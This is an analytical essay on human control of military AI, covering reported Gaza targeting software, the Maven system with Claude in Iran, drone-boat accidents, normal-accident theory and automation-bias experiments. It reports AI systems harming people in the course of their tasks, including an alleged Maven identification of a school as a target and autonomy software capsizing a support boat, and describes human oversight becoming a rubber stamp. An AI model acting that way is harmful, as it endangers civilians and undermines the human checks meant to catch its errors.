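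The best-known figure for review time is about 20 seconds per target. It comes from an investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the investigation in +972 Magazine in 2024, based on unnamed Israeli sources, and Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) relay its main claims in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. One source said that he normally spent this long on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male, and that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The investigation also reported that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people with a loose connection to militant groups or none.

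The Israeli army disputed this account. It said in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that its software helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person describing his own practice, and it is unclear how typical he was. If the figures are roughly right, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target gets through 180 in an hour, of whom about 18 would be wrongly marked. Checking that each target is male could catch only the women among them. Spending ten minutes on each target would require 30 times as many reviewers, or one-thirtieth as many targets.

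Abraham had reported in 2023 on Habsora (in English, the Gospel), which recommends places to bomb. Amoroso and colleagues repeat the claim that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. They also quote an unnamed source who compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. But 100 targets a day would not alone force anyone to hurry, since one reviewer working eight hours could spend almost five minutes on each. If the source is right about the haste, commanders probably chose that pace.

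American forces used a comparable system, the Maven Smart System, in their 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven helps operators identify and strike targets, and its proposals pass through the chain of command for approval (Küsters and Conradie, 2026, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*). It incorporates Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Küsters and Conradie write that people had formal authority to approve or veto every AI-generated target, but that press investigations and legal analyses indicate this oversight did not work as designed.

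Estimating the time per target in Iran requires the number of reviewers, the hours they worked and the number of proposals they handled. The number of strikes is a poor substitute because planners may have examined some targets months before the war, and reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject.

The most serious allegation about Maven in Iran has weak support. On the first day of open American hostilities, a strike hit an elementary school, and Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. Küsters and Conradie consider it "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target, but they cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that people wrongly blamed AI.

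### Extending human control to software that recommends

International debate about human control has focused on autonomous weapon systems, usually with a demand for "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 used the phrase to distinguish real control from perfunctory control. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the demand should extend to decision-support systems, even though a person approves every attack.

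Amoroso and colleagues argue that one role of a human supervisor is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the system can't catch itself. Pressure from superiors can take away the time this needs, even when the reviewer keeps formal authority. Incentives can also discourage reviewers from overriding the software, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame personally, while one who approves a bad proposal can blame the software. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want rules that protect reviewers' ability to check the software's proposals. Under their proposed standard, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered judgment of its recommendations, estimate the likely effects of acting on them, and reject them. They would write this standard into a treaty or, failing that, into national doctrine and military manuals.

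Amoroso and colleagues also apply the argument to nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI hope that faster processing would leave leaders more of that time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system could raise a rare false alarm with catastrophic results, so people would have to verify its warnings, which could use up the minutes saved. This objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because officials also have to verify warnings from existing radars and satellites. Only the extra checking that AI requires would reduce the time it saves.

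Amoroso and colleagues argue that under extreme time pressure, the person who makes the final decision may provide only a façade of control. They are answering the objection that this person already serves as a fail-safe. A stronger objection would accept their point but deny that software is the problem, since officers also rushed through target lists that human analysts had typed up. On this view, a commander who gives reviewers 20 seconds is at fault, and the law of war already requires attackers to take precautions. A new standard for software might then only add delay, while leaving equally careless reviews of human-made lists unchanged.

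This objection has a lot of merit. Amoroso and colleagues themselves trace the haste in Gaza to pressure from superiors, and they think existing law can already be read as requiring control over decision-support systems. But the objection understates the change in scale. Analysts who produce 50 targets a year can't overwhelm their reviewers, but software that produces hundreds a day can, even if nobody decides to make the reviews careless. A rule about review time or staffing would address that directly and could apply to target lists from any source.

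Küsters and Conradie support meaningful human control, but they argue that if Western states adopt it alone, those states take on its disadvantages while their adversaries do not, and the wider humanitarian benefits may not follow. They would pair it with international commitments that each side can verify. Verification would be hard because a recorded approval looks the same whether someone considered it for 20 seconds or an hour.

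The standard is also vague about how much checking is enough. Average review time is a crude measure, because some targets are obvious and others would still be doubtful after a day's study. A commander could learn more by mixing known false targets into the list, with safeguards to ensure that nobody attacks them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve nearly all of them, the review is not protecting people from mistaken attacks, even if it takes a long time.

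## Why interacting systems fail in ways nobody planned

A supervisor with enough time and few enough systems can still lose control because of how the systems affect one another. During a US Navy test in mid-2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone's autonomy software switched on too early. The software had a rule to stay at least 80 metres from every other object, including the support boat, so the drone sped away while still tied to it, then swerved from side to side in front of it. The support boat's captain had no way to take over the drone, and his boat capsized and threw him into the water. These details come from Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a blog post that quotes a longer report. According to Reuters, the captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

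The distance rule and the tow rope were both sensible precautions. Together they caused the accident, because the drone kept pulling away from a boat it was tied to.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which attributes them to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when it has many links that can combine in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled when its parts are linked so directly that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, since anyone can see what will fall next. An army's supply network is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistaken fuel order may cause unexpected problems elsewhere, but someone usually has days to fix them.

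### Perrow's argument

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre (2016) retells in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, which the control panel also did not show.

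All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. In the meantime they had about 2,000 alarms to interpret, and some of their corrective actions were wrong.

Perrow's general argument has five premises:

1. Every part of a system sometimes fails, including its people and procedures.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures in unrelated parts can combine, and there are too many combinations for anyone to foresee or test.
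3. Operators often misread a new combination, because their training and instruments reflect the ones that designers expected.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.
5. Extra safety devices cannot remove the risk, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

He concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, whatever its operators do. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

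Software contains errors even after rigorous testing. Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines of code, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though most are probably harmless.

The fifth premise is easier to overstate. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists redundancy as a cause of accidents because backups make a system harder to understand and can encourage people to take risks. But its example of redundancy is a skydiver's reserve parachute, which is plainly worth carrying. Perrow's argument works with the weaker claim that backups cannot reduce the risk to zero.

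That leaves open how long "eventually" is. Perrow thought that for the most dangerous systems, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". The choice depends heavily on whether to expect an accident every year or every thousand years, and his theory gives no way to calculate that.

### How interactions multiply

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of systems matters. Each system in a group can form a pair with every other, so:

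*number of pairs = number of systems × (number of systems − 1) ÷ 2*

Suppose that each pair has a one-in-100,000 chance per hour of a harmful interaction.

| Systems | Pairs | One harmful interaction about every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 10 | 45 | 2,200 hours (three months) |
| 100 | 4,950 | 20 hours |

A force of 100 systems has 110 times as many pairs that could interact harmfully as a force of 10, so small tests can be very misleading. Suppose two systems had a 99 per cent chance of running together for 1,000 hours without an accident. At the same rate per pair, a force of 100 would average about one accident a day.

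The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and the calculation rests on several assumptions, including that every pair can interact. If each of the 100 systems could affect only its six nearest neighbours, there would be 300 pairs and a harmful interaction about every two weeks. Keeping systems apart, or on separate data links, is therefore an effective precaution.

The calculation also assumes that each pair's chance of a harmful interaction is constant and independent of the other pairs. A jammed signal could disturb many pairs at once, so accidents would come in clusters after long quiet periods. The calculation also ignores interactions that need three systems. A hundred systems form 161,700 groups of three. If each group had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful interaction per hour, one would occur about every six hours on average.

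### Collisions and stalled boats

Tests of uncrewed boats have already produced accidents involving more than one machine. In July 2025, two boats built by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided off California during a US Navy test, according to Reuters. One had stopped unexpectedly, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) says this was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

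A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both this collision and the towing accident. The person mentioned breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one unnamed source.

Two months before the collision, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on the same autonomy software, Anduril's Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, along with the Navy's statement that it handled the exercise safely.

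Idling is a reasonable response to a fault when a boat is alone, but it can put the boat in the way of others that are still moving, as happened in the July collision. Designers therefore can't determine whether stopping is safe by examining each boat separately.

### Organisations with few accidents

Researchers such as Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick are more optimistic than Perrow. They study what they call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, whose crew launches and lands jets on a crowded, moving deck. They attribute these organisations' good records to constant practice, backups, close attention to small failures and learning from near-accidents.

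Some of the clearest numbers in their favour come from American submarines. Scharre cites an admiral's testimony that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified, compared with the 13 or so it would have lost at the old rate.

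Submarine design changed a lot over those decades, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, Perrow's theory does little to explain why the improvement was so large, or why Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents than American ones, whereas the high-reliability school can explain both.

High-reliability theory is weak at prediction, because researchers recognise a high-reliability organisation largely by its record, and a lucky organisation can have a good record too. A carrier crew also improves by repeating the same operations, while militaries would get little practice before a war between large autonomous forces. Scharre doubts that many military communities and countries could all maintain SUBSAFE's standards. UNIDIR adds that a careful culture among operators may not be enough when the weapon acts largely out of their sight. A commander might even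 choose radio silence to surprise the enemy, giving up the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

### Sagan's nuclear test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of nuclear weapons as his test. UNIDIR reproduces his summary of their disagreements, which include these:

| Subject | High-reliability school | Perrow's school |
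|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other aims |
| Backups | They make a reliable system from unreliable parts | They add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations safe | Nobody can train for an accident they have not imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from their accidents | Denial and faulty reporting distort the lessons |

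The schools also disagree about how far to decentralise decisions, which bears on whether control needs a central staff.

The nuclear record partly supports each school. No country has used a nuclear weapon by accident, which fits the optimistic view, but there have been alarming near misses. In 1979, officers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, initially believed that a Soviet attack was under way because someone had left a training tape in a computer. Early-warning radars showed that there was no attack. This backup worked as the high-reliability school would expect, but the false alarm came from a training aid interfering with the warning system, which is the sort of interaction Perrow described.

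Less than a year later, a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm at NORAD. Commanders told the national security adviser that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform the president when NORAD realised the mistake.

A lapse in 2007 fits neither theory well. An American bomber flew between two bases with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were aboard, and the weapons sat unsecured until the next day. People in an organisation with every reason to be careful had stopped following the handling rules. The lapse did not require a complicated interaction or a fast-spreading fault.

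Scharre describes Sagan's book as an analysis from the normal-accidents perspective. The near misses support Perrow's claim that good organisations cannot foresee everything. They are weaker evidence that catastrophe is inevitable, because in the false alarms people or backups caught the error in time.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide a well-documented case of competing automated systems reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of shares in large American companies, fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes.

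According to the official report that Scharre summarises, the trouble began with a program that made a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Its users could have set it to account for price and time but did not. High-frequency trading programs, which trade faster than people can follow, then interacted with it and drove prices down rapidly.

Later investigators disputed this account. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to several causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

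The dispute matters for weapons. If the official report is right, harmless programs caused a crash by accident. But if manipulation played a large part, someone profited from knowing how other people's programs would react, and a military enemy has much stronger reasons to try the same thing.

Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too quickly and give people time to step in. Sudden falls still happen, and on one day in August 2015 the breakers halted trading more than 1,000 times across several exchanges.

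### Why nobody can halt both sides

No outside body can halt opposing weapons the way an exchange can halt trading. As Scharre writes, in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A commander who pauses one side's weapons leaves them exposed to the other side's, and any pause built into a weapon has the same problem.

An accident could start between two countries' armed patrol boats if one country's boats switch on a targeting radar when an unknown vessel comes within two kilometres, and the other's open fire when a targeting radar locks on to them. Each rule is defensible, and each fleet could patrol for years without trouble. But the first time the two fleets met at close range, one would fire on the other, although neither government had decided to fight.

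Testing would not reveal this, because neither country knows the other's rule. Each has good reason to keep its rule secret, since an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Traders hide their programs for similar reasons, but they at least share a market whose operator can see every order and halt all trading at once.

Communication between governments may not help much in a crisis. Scharre notes that Moscow had a hotline to Washington in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. A denial from Washington would have been worth little, because the United States would also have denied a real attack.

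The comparison with markets also exaggerates the danger in some ways. Boats take time to reach each other and carry limited ammunition, while trading programs can trade repeatedly within a second. Scharre presents a "flash war", in which fighting escalates beyond human control, as a possibility rather than something that has happened.

However, uncrewed weapons have begun to fight each other. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ukraine claimed the first destruction of one drone boat by another, in a machine-gun attack. The attack was deliberate, and people were probably still controlling the pace, since Reuters reported that Ukraine's drone boats were mainly remote-controlled as of 2025.

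### A fault that repeats

Scharre also argues that autonomy makes accidents larger even when the fault lies in a single type of weapon rather than in interactions with an enemy. A faulty autonomous weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Identical weapons are likely to have the same fault, so many could fail together.

He compares several radar-hunting weapons, supposing that all share a fault that makes them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and has little chance to find a wrong target. Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one radar. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could destroy one friendly radar after another. A person who had to approve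 each attack could stop the drone after the first mistake.

Scharre also describes a shared fault. When a group of F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. Testing had not revealed the problem. Scharre thinks thousands of people would be very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, so human variety offers some protection.

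Automated systems can do more damage at once than human crews, even if they are safer on average. Suppose an army has 20 air-defence batteries, and each human crew mistakenly shoots down one friendly aircraft every 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the army loses 200 aircraft. Now suppose automated batteries share a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours and makes each fire four missiles at friendly aircraft. If every missile hits, the army loses 80 aircraft. That is fewer than half as many, but the army loses them all in one afternoon and could lose the war as a result.

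Differences between human operators may protect less than Scharre suggests, because armies train people to behave alike. After the Patriot shootings of 2003, an Army investigation criticised a whole community of operators for "trusting the system without question". UNIDIR notes that high-reliability organisations reduce human variability to prevent errors. An army that does this successfully may make fewer mistakes, but its operators are more likely to share those that remain.

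### Whether a person can break the chain

Scharre prefers to have a person approve each attack wherever possible. He compares this person to a circuit breaker, because the approval separates one attack from the next and prevents a single fault from causing many.

UNIDIR, which consulted Scharre among other experts, doubts this is enough. Operators may have a very incomplete picture of what a complex weapon is doing. Automation can also add to their work, since they must anticipate the machine as well as the enemy. UNIDIR warns that operators could become scapegoats for systems they could not reasonably control.

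These doubts apply more to preventing an accident than to limiting one. An operator who misses the fault before the first wrong shot may still recognise it afterwards. Scharre points out that people failed to prevent the 2003 shootings but did stop them from becoming a longer series. To limit an accident, the operator must still learn quickly that the shot was wrong, which is easier beside a battery than with a distant drone whose radio link is down.

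Scharre accepts that requiring human approval can also lead to deaths in a large missile attack. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a mode in which they can fire without human approval. He considers these less worrying than other autonomous weapons because they protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, do not target people, and have operators close enough to disable them physically.

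UNIDIR suggests a ban or moratorium as one option, though in 2016 it thought the prospects were dim. Anyone introducing autonomous weapons would then have to show that they are safe. Large trials could provide part of the evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful interactions is below one in 100,000 per pair per hour, engineers would have to run two systems together for about 34 years without an accident. With 100 systems running together, they would need only about 60 hours, but they could not include the enemy's weapons in the trial.

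## Why supervisors accept wrong advice from machines

A person who approves each attack can stop a faulty weapon only by noticing that it is wrong. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, makes this less likely. An operator makes an omission error by missing something because the machine missed it, such as an incoming missile that air-defence software never flagged. An operator makes a commission error by following the machine's wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly jet that the software labelled hostile.

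Complacency is checking a machine too rarely, whether or not the machine then makes a mistake. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

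Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example because its crew disregarded correct data.

A supervisor who accepts wrong advice is not always biased. Supervisors who know that a machine is usually right, and who cannot check its advice, may be sensible to follow it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The fault can also lie with the organisation. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers. They apply this to Lavender, the software that reportedly marked suspected militants in Gaza. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they write that the claim that reviewers had only seconds per target was probably wrong, and that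 the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

### Right 98 per cent of the time

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 2 per cent of them are wrong. A supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 98 per cent of the time and lets 20 errors through. A second supervisor examines each case, judges nine in ten correctly, and overrides the software whenever they disagree.

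| | Approves everything | Checks and overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | 2 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 98 |
| Correct decisions | 98% | 90% |

The second supervisor catches 18 of the 20 errors but has the worse record, because 98 of her 116 overrides, about five in six, are mistakes. If she learns how each case turned out, she may well stop overriding the software.

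Her checking prevents 18 wrong approvals but causes 98 wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm if a wrong approval is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection (98 ÷ 18). That is probably true when the target is a building that might be a school and will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be when the target is a missile heading for a ship. She could also send the 116 disputed cases to someone else for a closer look instead of rejecting them. Those cases make up about a ninth of the original list but include 18 of the 20 errors.

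Better software makes the problem worse in one respect. If only two recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same supervisor would reject about 100 good ones to catch those two. Supervisors would therefore have less reason to reject advice, and experiments suggest that people respond accordingly. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

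### What happens to people who only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so they leave the operator with the rest, which tends to include the rare and difficult cases.

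The operator of an automated plant has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but skills fade without use, and an operator who mostly watches gets little practice. The operator will also usually have to take over in the situations that need the most skill. Watching is hard too, because people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. If the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

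Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, explained how people lose situation awareness when they watch a machine do a task instead of doing it themselves. She divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next, three levels that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also use in their work on drones. An operator tracking an aircraft by hand has to read its height and speed, work out what sort of aircraft it is, and predict where it will go. An operator watching software track the aircraft can see the same numbers without needing to identify the aircraft or predict its path.

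Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which a computer program gave varying amounts of help and then failed. They identified several ways in which awareness can decline:

1. The watcher trusts the machine and looks at it less often.
2. The watcher takes information in passively instead of using it to make decisions.
3. The machine gives the watcher less feedback than doing the task by hand would.

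When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of lost awareness was that people watched the program passively, and that people who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. If they are right, a better alarm or a stricter rule about looking at the screen will help only a little, because a supervisor can look at the right number without thinking about it.

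One remedy is to give the operator more to do. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recommends this for some systems, accepting a higher workload to keep people engaged. But commanders often automate so that one person can supervise more vehicles or approve more targets, and each task returned to the operator reduces how many that person can handle.

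### A flight simulator and a missile table

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. In it, 80 students flew a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half relied on the instruments alone. The other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could always check it against the instruments.

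When the computer failed, the students without it outperformed those who had it. Cummings reports that 39 of the 40 students with the computer made commission errors, meaning they followed its wrong advice at least once, even though the instruments contradicted it. The count does not show how often they did so.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people facing identical events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused the omission errors, which rules out the simpler explanation that the students were inattentive and would have missed the same events anyway. People with the aid did modestly better on all the other events, where it worked properly. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its errors, which is the reason a weapon has a human supervisor.

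The early experiment that came closest to weapons control concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The US Navy expected that a single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert based on its fuel, warhead and original target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of that choice a computer should make.

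Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and each worked through two scenarios on paper. Both scenarios showed a table of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each missile. In one, the table also had circles that ranked the possible missiles from worst fit to best, supposedly according to a computer's calculation. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because it left out a piece of intelligence that the students had received.

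The ranking made the students significantly faster, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, it made no significant difference to accuracy, but students with a wrong ranking chose the correct missile significantly less often than students with a correct ranking (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain decided that the computer should find which missiles could reach the target, a tedious search with a definite answer, but should not recommend one.

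That was a reasonable precaution, but the result does not prove that the ranking misled anyone. Students with the wrong ranking also had to weigh the extra intelligence, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect.

Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also cites the experiment in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* as evidence against weapons that select a target and ask a person to approve it. The experiment did not test that arrangement, because every student chose among several missiles instead of approving or vetoing a single proposal. The result fits another of his warnings better, that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list unless they have time to think.

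### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the question in a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, described to the participant as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied all of this, including whether the advice was right.

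Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence about experts is thin because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual questions about AI correctly.

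In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Apart from the practice scores, the figures in the table come from the easier rounds, in which all three features were at least partly visible.

| | Cadets | Public |
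|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and fourth rows are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The third row is a better guide to how often people accept wrong advice, because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

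Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The cadets also responded more to what they read about the adviser, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

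Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation in the practice scores. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer, so following the adviser may have been sensible. The cadets could do the task, so they had a reason to reject bad advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The cadets also took part three years later than the public, and all of them were volunteers from one course.

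The figures for rejecting right advice need more caution. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. They also seem to have miscounted the rounds. They write that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, and the published analysis has 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. If so, the 44 per cent figure for algorithm aversion is much too high, and the experiment does not show that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice.

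Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. Participants judged from uncertain visual evidence whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, which considerably reduced their accuracy. They had little to check the robot against, whereas an aircraft's wings stayed on the screen for a few seconds and could be compared with a guide. Deference probably depends at least as much on whether people can verify advice as on how much they trust machines.

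### From a survey to a battle

Experiments like the comparison between well-tested and barely tested advisers can show whether a change in wording, training or screen design shifts people's decisions, because the researchers control everything else. They are much less useful for estimating how often officers in combat would follow wrong advice.

Some differences between the aircraft experiments and combat would make officers more likely than participants to accept wrong advice. About half of the advice in the experiments was wrong, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than an officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row. Participants were also not tired or frightened, and had no other task. Other differences would make officers less likely to accept wrong advice. A careless answer could kill someone in combat but not in the experiments, and an officer who knows a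 particular system may recognise the situations in which it tends to fail.

The aircraft task also could not reveal omission errors, because participants always answered before any advice appeared and so never had the chance to relax and wait for an alarm. This leaves a large gap in the evidence about military supervisors, who spend much of their time waiting in this way.

### Whether time pressure makes it worse

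The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias, even though checking advice takes longer than accepting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

Each result makes sense for a different kind of task. If checking the advice is slow, a hurried person will skip the check. An officer who has to approve a target from a long intelligence file is in this position. But reading advice and comparing it with one's own view also takes time, so a person who can form an opinion quickly may skip the advice instead. A gunner who can see the target is closer to this case.

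The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first did this alone, then saw the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

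An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The rate among cases with wrong advice was higher, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right.

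Time pressure appeared to make the errors larger. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points in the 19 cases with a countdown, compared with 19 points in the 19 cases without one. With so few cases and such varied estimates, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI in general. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance across all cases rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant increase.

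The AI still reduced the experts' average error, with or without the countdown. But with its help, 38 classifications went from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts vary when they repeat such estimates and no group repeated the task without help.

In their longer analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. They treat this as anchoring, or giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. Yet averaging two independent estimates is generally rational, according to research they cite. It does harm when one estimate is badly wrong and the person cannot tell. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

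Rosbach and colleagues note that a ten-second limit on one image is not much like a shift in which work keeps arriving. Supervisors of weapons usually face both deadlines and competing tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to competing tasks. Removing the deadline might therefore achieve little if one officer still had to watch six screens.

### Explanations

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared 37 studies of software that explains its advice and found that they contradict one another, although explanations should in principle help people notice when the advice is wrong. Some explanations increased users' confidence in one system and their doubts about another. People who saw evidence against a recommendation considered it for longer in some studies, but in others the evidence only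 added to their mental workload. Overloaded users tended either to accept whatever the AI recommended or to stop using it.

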